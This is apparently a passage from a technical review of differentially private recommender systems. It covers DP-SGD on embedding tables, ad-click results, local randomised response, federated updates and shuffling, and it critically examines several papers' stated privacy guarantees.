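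None of this adds to ε. The vectors for the facts depend only on public information and on item vectors that are already differentially private, so the post-processing rule covers them. As ε gets smaller, the best α gets larger, and the system gradually shifts from collaborative filtering to content filtering.

This version also replaces the strict cap on ratings with weights, much as Mironov and McSherry did. The squares of each person's weights must sum to at most a fixed total. If each user's ratings are weighted equally, someone with four times as many ratings as another user has half the weight on each. In the experiments, a person's ratings of less popular films get more weight.

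The paper tests three kinds of public information on MovieLens 10M, with user-level privacy budgets (ε) from 1 to 20. The first is genre, topic and cast data from Wikidata, a free online database. The second is a list of similar films for each film, and the third is the ratings of up to 70,152 other people, which the experiment treats as public. Public information closes up to 60% of the accuracy gap between private and non-private models, and helps most when ε is small.

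Public ratings from other people help most overall. Ratings from a thousand people improve the predictions about as much as the best result from Wikidata facts, and with 50,000 or more people, the private model comes close to the non-private one even at strict privacy settings. Wikidata helps most for less popular films, probably because it covers them better. The most popular quarter of the films receives 90% of the public ratings but only 37% of the Wikidata entries. Cast lists alone provide most of Wikidata's benefit.

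The Wikidata result is the most convincing of the three on privacy. Few services have tens of thousands of users who have knowingly made their histories public, and those users may have different tastes from the rest. The lists of similar films came from a non-private model trained on MovieLens 20M. If any of the people whose ratings trained that model are also in MovieLens 10M, ε doesn't limit what the lists reveal about them.

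How well the approach works on other services depends on how well they describe their items. Films have careful, detailed records of who made them and who appears in them. On a site where anyone can upload a song or a video, many items may have little more than a title. For these, the paper suggests computing similarities from the content itself, such as the sound of a recording.

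## Adding noise to the training of neural recommenders

Many large services feed user and item vectors into a neural network instead of multiplying them together. The network can combine the vectors with other information, such as the order in which someone watched their last 20 films. No formula gives the network's best parameters directly, so engineers train it by gradient descent. The standard way to make that training private is DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016.

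### One step of DP-SGD

The network learns from examples. In a film recommender, one example might be 20 films a person watched in a row, paired with the film they watched next. The gradient for an example is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that measures how the prediction error would change if that parameter changed. Ghazi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large Embedding Models*, set out the procedure for each step:

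1. The server draws a batch by including each example independently with a small probability q.
2. It computes each example's gradient and shortens any gradient whose Euclidean length exceeds a limit C. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum, and divides by the batch size B.
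4. It multiplies the result by the step size η and subtracts it from the parameters.

Clipping limits how much one example can change the sum to C, and the noise multiplier σ sets the size of the noise relative to C. Software called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε for T steps from σ, q and a chosen δ. Engineers usually choose a target ε first and use the accountant to find the σ they need.

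The random draw in the first step provides much of the protection. Suppose σ = 1, and the noisy sum is 3C further in the direction of Ben's gradient than the sum of the other examples' gradients. If an observer knew that the batch would include Ben's example whenever it was in the data, this result would be 12.2 times as likely with his example in the data as without it. But if each example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn, the ratio is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 12.2, or about 1.011. The accountant combines thousands of such ratios.

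Many implementations instead shuffle the data and go through it in batches of fixed size, then report ε as if they had drawn each example independently. Ghazi and colleagues acknowledge doing this in their own experiments. *Scalable DP-SGD* finds substantial gaps between the privacy of the two procedures, so the true ε may be higher than the reported one.

### Drawing the batch by user

The procedure above protects each training example separately, but one interaction can appear in several examples, and one person can contribute many. If the training data contain every run of 21 films in a viewer's history, a single viewing can appear in 21 examples, once as the film to predict and 20 times as one of the earlier films used for the prediction. By group privacy, the limit for that viewing is 21ε, and the limit for a whole history is usually far higher.

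To protect a whole history directly, the server samples users instead of examples. For each sampled user, it computes one gradient from all of their examples, or from a fixed number of them, and clips it to length C. Adding or removing Ben's whole history then changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C.

If a service has 100,000 users with 100 examples each, a given example has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in a random batch of 1,000 examples, while a given user has a 1 in 100 chance of being in a random batch of 1,000 users. Sampling users therefore protects privacy less, and the server needs a larger σ to reach the same ε in the same number of steps. Each user's gradient is more reliable than a single example's because it averages 100 examples, but computing it takes 100 times as much work. Someone with 5,000 examples has no more influence on the model than someone with five,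 so training makes less use of the most active users' data.

A "user-level" privacy guarantee may not cover everything a user did. Fang, Du and Wu (2022), in *Differentially private recommender system with variational autoencoders*, draw batches by user, clip each user's gradient and call the result user-level privacy. But their formal definition compares datasets that differ in a single data sample from one user. It is "user-level" mainly in that each user can choose a separate ε.

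### A million rows, of which a batch uses a thousand

Most of the parameters in a large recommender are in embedding tables. Each table has a row of numbers for every item, user or other category, and the network looks up the rows for the categories that appear in each training example. The rows do the same job as the vectors in matrix factorisation. *LazyDP* (Lim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) describes tables of hundreds of gigabytes, and a standard benchmark model in which one training step reads only 0.03% of the table.

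If no example in the batch includes a film, the gradient for that film's row in the embedding table is zero, and ordinary training leaves the row unchanged. DP-SGD still has to add noise to the row, because otherwise anyone who compared the table before and after the step could see which films the batch contained.

If a table has a million rows of 64 numbers each, and a batch of 1,000 examples uses 1,000 different rows, ordinary training changes 64,000 numbers in that step. DP-SGD changes all 64 million and needs a fresh random draw for each, so it does about a thousand times as much work on the table. Over 10,000 steps, it needs 640 billion draws.

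The noise also damages what the table has learned. In each step, one example can move its row by a distance of at most ηC/B. The noise moves every number in the table by a random amount with standard deviation σ times that distance. Because independent noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, after T steps the noise has moved a row of d numbers by about σ√(Td) times ηC/B. A row therefore has to appear in at least

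σ√(Td)

examples, all pushing it the same way, before its useful movement can match the noise. With σ = 1, T = 10,000 and d = 64, the answer is 800 examples. The average row in this table appears in only ten, so it ends up with at least 80 times as much noise as signal. An item that appears in one example per thousand is used 10,000 times, and its vector can survive. As in private ALS, the same amount of noise that a popular film can absorb wipes out what the model knows about an obscure one.

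### Avoiding the noise on unused rows

The simplest remedy is to add noise only to the rows that the batch uses. In *EANA*, Berlowitz, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this at Google on a film recommender and a much larger model trained on the activity of 4.6 billion people. The table shows the training speed in steps per second.

| Entries in the table | No noise | DP-SGD | EANA |
|---|---|---|---|
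| 27,278 (films) | 363 | 78 | 223 |
| 100,000 | 236 | 37 | 175 |
| 5 million | 232 | 1.3 | 70 |

A production model may need 20 million steps. At the speeds in the last row, that would take 178 days with DP-SGD, a little over three days with EANA, and one day without noise.

Berlowitz and colleagues state that EANA no longer provides differential privacy, because someone who watches the training can see which rows change. They argue that a person who sees only the finished model learns much less, since almost every row has received noise by then. But they prove a bound only for a simple linear model trained in one pass over the data, and only if the examples use every coordinate often enough.

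Rare items don't meet that condition. If Ben is the only listener who has played a certain album, its row changes from its starting value only if he is in the data. Lim and colleagues note that, conversely, a row still at its starting value reveals that nobody in the data used that item.

The noise in these experiments was also very small, with noise multipliers of 0.001 and 0.01. If the term has its usual meaning, one example could change the sum by at least 100 times the standard deviation of the noise, so it is not surprising that the models stayed nearly as precise as those trained without noise. Berlowitz and colleagues report no ε for the trained models and rely on tests of how well the models memorized planted records.

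Lim and colleagues keep all of the noise but postpone it. A row that no batch reads for 1,000 steps has no effect on training during those steps, so the server can add all of the postponed noise just before the next read. This takes only one Gaussian draw, because the sum of 1,000 independent draws has the same distribution as a single draw with √1,000, or about 32, times the standard deviation. The server has to look one batch ahead and record when each row last received noise, which takes less than 1% of the model's memory.

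This made training about 119 times as fast as DP-SGD on average. For a 96-gigabyte model, training took roughly twice as long as it did without noise. The finished model has the same distribution as one trained with DP-SGD, so the guarantee still holds against someone who sees only that model. The server must add any remaining noise before it releases the model. The published pseudocode omits this step, without which rows not used in recent batches would have too little noise.

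LazyDP protects less than DP-SGD against someone who can watch the training, such as an untrusted server that receives gradients from users' devices. Even before a device sends gradients, the rows it downloads reveal private facts about its user. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) describe a system that addresses this leak. LazyDP also reduces only the computation, not the final amount of noise. The average row in the example still ends up with 80 times as much noise as signal, and Lim and colleagues did not measure accuracy.

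Ghazi and colleagues reduce both the computation and the accumulated noise by choosing privately which rows to train. Their first method, DP-FEST, picks the most frequently used rows before training, using public counts or noisy private ones, and never trains the others. Their second, DP-AdaFEST, chooses again at every training step. The server counts how many examples in the batch use each row, limiting how much each example can contribute, and adds Gaussian noise to the counts. It then updates only the rows whose noisy counts reach a threshold.

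Suppose each example uses one row, the noise on the counts has a standard deviation of 5, and the threshold is 20. A row that 30 examples use passes 98% of the time. A row that one example uses passes about once in 14,000 steps, and an unused row passes about once in 32,000. Both rates are so low that the observer learns very little about whether anyone used a rare item, but the model also learns almost nothing about that item.

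The noisy counts use up some of the privacy budget. If their noise multiplier is σ₁ and that of the gradients is σ₂, the step costs as much privacy as a single DP-SGD step with

σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Ratios of 5 or 10 between σ₁ and σ₂ gave the best accuracy in the tests. At a ratio of 5, the gradients need only 2% more noise than in DP-SGD for the same ε. Unlike the other two remedies, this one keeps the guarantee even against someone who sees every step. In a timing test with a million rows, 100 steps took 0.32 seconds, compared with 6.6 seconds for DP-SGD. With ten million rows, they took 0.35 seconds, compared with 62 seconds for DP-SGD.

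### Accuracy on advertising data

The most detailed industrial evidence comes from advertising. In *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD*, Denison, Ghazi and colleagues (2022) trained models at Google for three tasks. One was to predict ad clicks in a public dataset of about 40 million ad views from the advertising company Criteo. The other two used private data to predict whether a click would lead to a "conversion", such as a purchase, and how many conversions would follow.

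For the first two tasks, the researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC). For clicks, this is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen ad view that led to a click than to one that didn't. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The table shows the AUC for clicks and, for all three tasks, the increase in error compared with training without privacy. For the first two tasks, the error is 1 minus the AUC.

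| ε per example | AUC for clicks | Added error, clicks | Added error, conversion or not | Added error, number of conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.774 | 16% | 10% | 97% |
| 1 | 0.779 | 14% | 10% | 86% |
| 3 | 0.789 | 9% | 9% | 68% |
| 10 | 0.794 | 6% | 7% | 61% |
| 50 | 0.795 | 6% | 6% | 41% |
| No privacy | 0.806 | – | – | – |

The percentages in the last column are hard to interpret because the error measure for that task leaves out a term that doesn't depend on the model. Its zero point is therefore arbitrary, and an increase of 97% doesn't mean the forecasts are twice as bad.

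For clicks, raising ε from 10 to 50 barely improves the AUC, which remains 0.011 below the non-private model's. Because the noise is much smaller at ε = 50, much of the remaining gap probably comes from clipping and the different training settings.

Batch size and the number of passes through the data mattered a great deal. The non-private model used batches of 1,024 examples and 5 passes, while the private models used batches of 65,536 and 150 passes. A larger batch raises each example's chance of inclusion, which requires a larger σ, but it also divides the noise by a larger number. In one comparison at ε = 0.5 with the same clipping limit, the model did no better than chance with batches of 1,024 (an AUC of 0.5), but reached an AUC of 0.774 with batches of 16,384 and more passes.

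DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every example, so large batches normally exhaust a processor's memory. Denison and colleagues avoided this with ghost clipping. The server computes the length of each gradient without storing the gradient, then uses that length to weight each example and computes the clipped sum in one step. An ordinary implementation ran out of memory at 64 examples, whereas ghost clipping could handle more than 500,000 at about the speed of non-private training.

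However, that comparison is per example, and going through the data 150 times instead of five still requires computing 30 times as many gradients. The model was also small, with about 78 million parameters. The 96-gigabyte model that Lim and colleagues tested is about 300 times as large, which probably explains why they found DP-SGD so much slower.

The privacy guarantee in these results applies to each ad view and its label. For someone with 200 ad views in the data, an ε of 0.5 per view becomes an ε of 100 for all of them together. Like most researchers, Denison and colleagues did not include the choice of training settings when calculating ε. They do not report using the private models in a live service.

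Ghazi and colleagues used the same kind of model to test their remedies. On the Criteo data, DP-AdaFEST made the gradient more than 500,000 times smaller than in DP-SGD, while the AUC fell by less than 0.005. Even if all 78 million parameters were in embedding tables, that would leave about 156 numbers to update per step, or a handful of rows. The model could evidently predict clicks almost as well as the DP-SGD model while learning very little about most individual categories. It had other information to use, including 13 numerical features. A recommender that ranks a large catalogue needs good vectors for its items, so the same reduction might reduce its accuracy much more.

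A second test imitated a service that keeps receiving new data. The models trained on 18 days of ad views and predicted clicks over the next six. Ordinary DP-SGD reached an AUC of about 0.732 at ε = 1 and 0.736 at ε = 8, compared with 0.785 without privacy. The private models did slightly worse when the server updated them daily than when it trained them on all 18 days at once, while the non-private model showed no such pattern.

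Results also depend on the design of the network. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (Parsarad and Wagner, 2025) found that neural collaborative filtering, which combines matrix factorisation with a neural network, lost less than 10% of its accuracy under DP-SGD at an ε of about 1, a smaller loss than that of simpler factorisation models. *Privacy Preserving Recommender Systems Balancing Personalization with Privacy* (2026) reports the reverse, but it is much weaker evidence because it describes a small project with synthetic customers.

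### Sequential, generative and language-model recommenders

Newer recommenders often treat a history as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such recommender trained with differential privacy, and none built on a generative or language model. The film model that Berlowitz and colleagues tested is a simple forerunner that predicts the next film from the previous 20, but they reported no ε for its results.

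Semantic IDs may make private training easier. Generative recommenders often replace each item's arbitrary number with a semantic ID, which is a short series of codes, and predict the next item by producing its codes. Similar items share some of these codes. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) reports that Google, Kuaishou and Meta have also deployed semantic IDs as inputs to models that rank items.

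Suppose three codes, each with 256 possible values, describe every item. That allows almost 17 million combinations, enough for the million items in the earlier example, but the table needs only 768 rows. With 1,000 examples per batch and one item per example, the average row would appear in about 39,000 examples over 10,000 steps, far more than the 800 it needs to match the noise. This calculation suggests only that the approach is worth testing, because items that share codes also share the corresponding vectors, and the model may find it harder to tell them apart. If the service derives the codes from users' behaviour instead of from item descriptions, the codes need privacy protection too.

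A recommender built on a language model can use an item's title as input instead of looking up its row in an embedding table. Because the language model has already been trained on public text, engineers can train only a small part of it on private histories. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to do this with DP-SGD, including training only the last layer and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains small matrices added to each layer. Training fewer parameters means DP-SGD adds noise to fewer gradient values.

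LoRA helps much less with a large item table. It represents the change to the table as the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. For a table with a million rows of 64 numbers, if the tall matrix has eight columns, the two matrices still contain about 8 million numbers, an eighth of the table's 64 million.

Tests on language tasks give a rough idea of how much accuracy a pretrained model may lose to added noise. At ε = 1 per example, Ghazi and colleagues' model classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.9% accuracy, compared with 94.3% without privacy. On matching questions to answers, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 83.5%. Predicting what a particular person will choose depends more on private histories than these tasks do, and less on general knowledge of language.

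### Use in live services

The same limited search found no company that had disclosed both the ε and the unit of privacy for a live recommender trained with DP-SGD. Such a system may exist without a research paper about it. According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), Google and Meta have used DP-SGD in machine learning services, and Google has released VaultGemma, a language model trained with it.

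Lower accuracy may be one obstacle to the adoption of private training. *RecPS* (2025), which proposes a way to score users' privacy risk, states that practitioners do not readily accept the loss of quality.

The closest example with published settings is the SwiftKey keyboard. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) describes how its developers trained a model on general text and then refined it on people's typing with DP-SGD. Their initial experiments used a target ε of 14 and a δ of 10⁻⁸. An ε of 14 lets an observer's odds rise by a factor of about 1.2 million, and readers can't tell from ε alone whether that limit applies to one sentence or to everything a person typed.

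## Adding noise on the user's device

DP-SGD and private matrix factorisation, as described so far, rely on a server that holds everyone's true history. Under local differential privacy, each user's device adds noise before it sends anything. The guarantee therefore holds against the company itself, and against anyone who breaks into its servers. A device's procedure M satisfies it if, for any two histories x and x′ that the user might have and every set S of possible messages,

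Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

As defined, local differential privacy protects a user's whole history. But many recommender papers apply it to one entry at a time, such as whether the user has played Fela Kuti, so their ε limits only what the company can learn about that entry.

### Randomised response on a listening history

A device can store a listening history as a row of yes/no entries, one for each artist in the catalogue. With randomised response, it reports each entry truthfully with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and otherwise reports the opposite. At ε = 1, the probability of a truthful report is 73%. A "yes" is e^ε times as likely from someone who has played the artist as from someone who hasn't, and a "no" is e^ε times as likely from someone who hasn't. Ferrara, Mancino and colleagues, in *An Analysis of the Impact of Differentially Private Data on Recommendation*, cite a proof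 that no other pair of probabilities preserves more of the truth at the same ε.

The server can't tell which answers are false, but it knows how often devices flip them and can correct the totals. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Privacy Preserving POI Recommendation*, estimate how many people have visited a place as

Σ (y′(e^ε + 1) − 1) / (e^ε − 1),

where y′ is 1 for a reported yes and 0 for a reported no, and the sum runs over all users. At ε = 1, each yes counts as 1.582 and each no as −0.582.

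*The Impact of Differential Privacy on Recommendation Accuracy and Popularity Bias* (Müllner, Lex and colleagues, 2024) uses a Last.fm dataset with 2,999 listeners and 78,799 artists, where the average listener has about 116 artists. Suppose 300 of these listeners have played a certain artist. With this method, an average of 219 of them report yes, and so do 726 of the 2,699 who haven't. The server receives 945 yeses and 2,054 noes, and estimates the number who have played the artist as 945 × 1.582 − 2,054 × 0.582, or about 300.

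The estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation is about 53 listeners, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise at ε = 1 on a trusted server. The average artist in this dataset has about four listeners, so the estimate for a typical artist is almost all noise. Adding users reduces the relative error for popular artists. With a thousand times as many users, the error for an artist that 10% of them play would fall from 18% of the count to 0.6%.

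Chen and colleagues use the noisy data only for such counts, because training a model directly on it would reduce accuracy. In a test on visits recorded by the app Foursquare, adding the noisy counts at ε = 1 raised their recommender's AUC from 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.78. On data from the Chinese service Koubei, the AUC rose only from 0.75 to 0.76. With 11,824 Foursquare users, the formula implies an error of about 104 visitors per place, but the average place has at most 66 records. If the devices randomised every entry, the benefit must have come mainly from the busiest places.

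Collaborative filtering depends on which artists the same people play, so totals aren't enough. If the server trains on the noisy histories, false artists far outnumber the true ones. The table shows what an average Last.fm listener's device would report.

| ε per entry | True artists reported | False artists reported | Share of reported artists that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 21,200 | 0.4% |
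| 3 | 110 | 3,730 | 3% |
| 5 | 115 | 530 | 18% |
| 8 | 116 | 26 | 81% |

The device loses few true artists, but so many artists are absent from each listener's history that even a small chance of flipping each one adds many false ones. At ε = 1, the server would receive about 63 million false records from the 2,999 listeners, along with 255,000 true ones. The two counts are equal only at an ε of about 6.5.

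Adding even 21,000 false artists doesn't hide a user's whole history. Suppose an observer knows the 116 artists Ben has played and has everyone's noisy histories without names. At ε = 1, about 85 of those artists appear in Ben's noisy history. In the noisy history of someone who has played none of them, about 31 appear, with a standard deviation of 5. Ben's count is 11 standard deviations higher, so the observer can easily pick out his history. By group privacy, the bound for his whole history is ε = 116.

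Müllner and colleagues take the mechanism from *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (2017), where each device sends a single bit about one counter, and ε covers everything the device sends in that round. A recommender that applies the same ε to each of 78,799 entries gives the user a much weaker guarantee.

How much a reported yes reveals also depends on the artist's popularity. At ε = 1, a yes for an artist with four listeners raises the chance that Ben is one of them from 0.13% to 0.36%. For an artist whom half the listeners play, it raises the chance from 50% to 73%. When ε is small, an attacker who sees a yes for an obscure artist is nearly certain that it is false, so Ben has little to deny. Ferrara and colleagues would still rate his deniability as low, because they measure it by how uncertain the attacker remains about the true answer. At ε = 8, a yes for the artist with four listeners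 would be 80% likely to be true.

### Two shortcuts and what they do to the guarantee

To save computation, Müllner and colleagues randomise only a sample of the artists a listener hasn't played. For each artist the listener has played, they draw one unplayed artist at random and apply randomised response to both. This reduces the average listener's randomised entries from 78,799 to 232. At a stated ε of 1, the noisy history contains about 85 artists the listener has played and 31 the listener hasn't.

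A calculation from the published formula shows that this weakens the guarantee a great deal. An artist whom the listener has played appears in the noisy data with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). An unplayed artist appears only if it is among the 116 that the procedure draws from 78,683, and if its answer is then flipped. The ratio of the two probabilities is

e^ε × 78,683/116,

or about 1,800 at ε = 1. Its natural logarithm, which should be at most 1, is about 7.5. The factor of 78,683/116 stays the same however small ε is, so the log-ratio never falls below 6.5. Strictly, no finite ε holds without a δ, because some very rare outputs are conclusive. For example, 232 yeses could only come from someone who has played at least 116 artists.

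The shortcut weakens protection most for popular artists. In the earlier example of an artist with 300 listeners, full randomised response mixed 219 true yeses with 726 false ones. The shortcut spreads its false answers evenly over the whole catalogue, so this artist gets only about one false yes alongside the 219 true ones. A yes for this artist is therefore about 99.5% likely to be true.

A second shortcut replaces some ratings with random ones. *Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy* (Müllner, Kowald and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies protecting only selected ratings. Its method keeps each protected rating with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and otherwise replaces it with a random number of stars for a random item the user hasn't rated.

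These probabilities make keeping a rating e^ε times as likely as replacing it, but differential privacy requires a limit on how much more likely an output can be under one input than under another. Suppose one of Ben's records is either five stars for *Titanic* or two stars for another film. If the record is the *Titanic* rating, the output "*Titanic*, five stars" has probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). If it is the other rating, the procedure must replace the record and then draw both *Titanic* and five stars. In MovieLens 1M, users have rated an average of about 165 of the 3,706 films, so the chance of drawing *Titanic* from the remaining films is about 1 in 3,540. The log of the ratio between the output's two probabilities therefore exceeds the stated ε by at least ln 3,540, or about 8.2, and by 9.8 if we count the five possible star values.

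An observer who sees only the complete noisy list and checks it for *Titanic* usually learns less than this, because any of Ben's other ratings could have turned into *Titanic*. At a stated ε of 0.1, the film is about 24 times as likely to appear if he rated it, a log-ratio of 3.2. Even at that setting, more than half of the ratings stay unchanged, which helps explain why the mean absolute error rose by only 10%, from 0.686 to 0.757, when the noise covered all ratings. A correct version of randomised response with 3,540 alternatives would leave fewer than one rating in 1,000 unchanged at ε = 1.

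Neither paper specifies which unit of data its ε protects, so the stated values might be correct under another reading. In both procedures, e^ε is the average ratio of true to false records in the noisy history. At ε = 1, a record has on average a 27% chance of being false, which gives the listener some deniability. Differential privacy, however, limits how much an observer's belief can change, and here someone who thought it 0.15% likely that Ben had played an artist may think it 73% likely after seeing the artist in his noisy history. The deniability also holds only on average, since a popular artist's appearance in the first procedure is almost certainly genuine.

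For the sampling procedure, ε may instead limit what an observer can learn if they already have the list of 232 entries and want to know which half is true. Each answer then changes the odds by a factor of at most e^ε. But the list itself reveals a lot, because it includes every artist the listener has played. The final recommendations may well reveal less than the noisy data, but under the post-processing rule they have only the guarantee that the data already had, so restricting the claim to them does not help.

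Müllner and colleagues credit the sampling step to Chen and colleagues. But the earlier paper samples absences to give the recommender training examples of places that users did not visit, and its formula for private counts uses an answer from every user. The recall losses reported in the 2024 paper therefore occur under much weaker protection than the stated ε suggests.

The same uncertainty affects a 2025 comparison by Parsarad and Wagner, who tested local noise and DP-SGD on four recommenders. Their formula gives each absent item a 1/(e^ε + 1) chance of being added, but they write that they perturb only positive feedback. If they only removed true items and added no false ones, every item left in the noisy data would certainly be genuine, and no finite ε would apply. They also warn that equal values of ε may not mean equal protection under the two methods.

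### Correcting similarities instead of histories

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DPLCF*, keep all the false items but avoid training on individual noisy histories. Their system works in three steps:

1. Each device applies randomised response to every entry in its user's history and uploads the result.
2. For each pair of items, the server estimates how many users have both and how many have at least one. Dividing the first number by the second gives the Jaccard similarity.
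3. The server sends all devices a list of the most similar items for each item. Each device combines these lists with its user's true history to make recommendations.

The server can extend the correction for counts to estimate how many users have both items in a pair. At ε = 1, a yes counts as 1.582 and a no as −0.582. The server multiplies each user's two values and adds up the products. Reporting both items adds 2.50 to the total, reporting only one adds −0.92, and reporting neither adds 0.34. Gao and colleagues make this correction by inverting a four-by-four matrix of flip probabilities.

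Gao and colleagues also test a form of randomised response that never removes a true item, but turns each absence into a false yes with probability e^−ε, or 37% at ε = 1. They say that this version satisfies the same ε, but they check only the ratio for a yes. A no can come only from someone who doesn't have the item. In their data on phone apps, the average person used 60 of 1,682 apps, so at ε = 1 the server could rule out about 1,000 apps with certainty. If the device sent ten reports with fresh noise, every app the person used would appear in all ten, and probably no other app would.

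To measure accuracy, the researchers hid the last item in each user's history, mixed it with 99 random items the user didn't have, and checked whether the hidden item ranked in the top ten. Random ordering would succeed 10% of the time. The table gives this hit rate at ε = 1. The app data cover 871 people, and the MovieLens data cover 74,529 people and 9,953 films. The last column uses a stricter test, in which the hidden film must rank in the top two.

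| Noise and method | Apps, top ten | Films, top ten | Films, top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary randomised response, corrected | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary randomised response, uncorrected | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| True items always kept, corrected | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| True items always kept, uncorrected | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The correction helps with films under ordinary randomised response, especially at the top of the list, but makes the app recommendations much worse. The number of users probably explains the difference. With 871 people, the noise in an estimated overlap has a standard deviation of about 28 people, and the average app has only 31 users. With 74,529 people, the standard deviation is about 260, and the average film has 1,900 viewers. Without correction, the similarities are heavily biased towards popular items, which often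 rank above 99 random alternatives in this test. A test against the full catalogue would be much harder.

For apps, the best result comes from the version whose ε doesn't hold for absences. The best hit rate among the methods that satisfy the stated guarantee is 0.55.

The guarantee covers one interaction. At ε = 1 per interaction, the bound for a whole history of 253 films, the average per person, is ε = 253. Gao and colleagues argue that hiding the effect of all a user's records would make personal recommendations impossible, but their system follows the billboard model, which avoids that problem. The obstacle to user-level privacy is that the extra noise would make the similarities less accurate.

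### Sending noisy updates to a shared model

In federated training, each device receives the current item vectors, calculates how its user's data would change them and sends that update to the server, which combines all the updates. For local differential privacy, the device adds noise to its update before sending it.

Adding noise to a user's updates doesn't hide which items the updates are for. With star ratings, a user's data change only the vectors of the films they rated. If Ben's phone sends updates for those films alone, the server learns which films he rated, however noisy the updates are. Minto, Haller and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger Privacy for Federated Collaborative Filtering With Implicit Feedback*, point out this leak in *Differentially Private Matrix Factorization* (2015), an early design for users who don't trust the recommender. *Federated matrix factorization for privacy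 preserving recommender* (2021) finds the same leak in an earlier federated system, and adds encryption and randomised response to hide both a rating's value and whether the rating exists.

The device can prevent this leak by choosing items without looking at the history. In *Successive Point-of-Interest Recommendation with Local Differential Privacy* (2019), the device picks one place at random from the whole catalogue and sends a noisy version of one number from that place's update. The name of the place reveals nothing about the user's history because every place was equally likely to be picked. But with 10,000 places and five numbers for each, the server receives only one of 50,000 numbers from each user per round.

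Shin, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Enhanced Matrix Factorization for Recommendation with Local Differential Privacy*, shrink each update before sending it. They use random projection, which replaces a long list of numbers with a much shorter list of random combinations. This makes better use of each message because one number from the short list carries information about many items. The server can recover the important parts of the long list if most of its entries are zero. The method also adds a factor that stabilises the noisy gradients. On film ratings and data from a dating site, it was more accurate than an existing private gradient descent algorithm, even though it hid both the items and the ratings.

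Minto and colleagues note that this recovery doesn't suit implicit feedback. A model of that kind also learns from the items a user hasn't played, so few entries in the update are zero. Their own system keeps the full update and sends more of it. In each round, the device picks k numbers at random, limits each to between −1 and 1, and sends a single plus or minus for each. For a number g, the probability of a plus is

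(g(e^ε − 1) + e^ε + 1) / (2e^ε + 2).

At ε = 2.5, this probability is 92% for g = 1, 50% for g = 0 and 8% for g = −1. The server can't learn much from one sign, but averaging many signs and rescaling gives an unbiased estimate of the update. The next table shows hit rates for ε = 2.5 and k = 100 after 20 rounds, again measured against 99 random films.

| Users | 1,000 films | 5,000 films | 9,781 films |
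|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 50,000 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

With 1,000 users, the system does about as well as random ordering. With 10,000, it learns to recommend from a catalogue of 1,000 films but not from the full one. A larger catalogue spreads the same number of reports over more vectors, so learning each vector takes more users.

On the full dataset of 75,040 users, the hit rate was 0.51, compared with 0.82 for ordinary matrix factorisation and 0.70 for DPLCF. Minto and colleagues argue that a significantly stronger guarantee makes up for their system's lower accuracy. They correctly multiply ε by k, which gives 250 per user for one round, but a user who takes part in all 20 rounds sends 2,000 reports, for a total of 5,000. Their DPLCF figures match those that Gao and colleagues published for ε = 1, where the limit was 253 for an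 average history and 9,953 for the most extreme change. By these figures, neither system gives a useful guarantee for a whole history, and the federated one is not clearly stronger.

Minto and colleagues also suggest that the same ε protects more when it applies to updates, because updates are less sensitive than raw histories. But the device calculates the update from the history, so ε sets the same limit on what the report can reveal about the history whether the noise is added to the history or the update. The actual leak is probably far below that limit, since many numbers in an update are near zero and their signs are nearly random, but measuring it would require an attack.

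More recent systems use the same approach. *Federated Conversational Recommender System* (2025) applies it to a recommender that talks with its users, adding noise to each device's updates before they reach the server. To judge the privacy of any such system, a reader needs to know how many updates each user sends and whether ε covers a single update or all of them.

### Shuffling the reports

A separate server, called a shuffler, can strengthen the privacy guarantee by removing names from the reports and mixing up their order before the company sees them. Suppose all 2,999 Last.fm listeners use randomised response at ε = 1 to answer whether they have played a certain artist. After shuffling, the company learns only how many said yes. The randomness gives this total a standard deviation of about 24, while Ben's true answer shifts its average by only 0.46.

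By a normal approximation, this gives an ε of about 0.07 at δ = 10⁻⁶, even against an observer who knows everyone else's true answer. If the observer is initially 50% sure that Ben has played the artist, they will almost always be between 48% and 52% sure after seeing the total. After seeing Ben's own report with his name on it, they would be 27% or 73% sure. The δ is necessary because in the most extreme case, where everyone happens to say yes, the total is still 2.72 times as likely if Ben has played the artist as if he hasn't.

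Shuffling can also protect whole histories if the shuffler mixes the answers about each artist separately. By the same approximation, all 116 of Ben's artists together then have an ε of about 0.9, compared with 116 without shuffling. But the company receives only a count for each artist. It can't tell that Ben's answers about Coltrane and Fela Kuti came from the same person, and collaborative filtering depends on such connections. If the shuffler kept each history together, the company could still make these connections, but an observer who knew Ben's artists could pick out his history as before.

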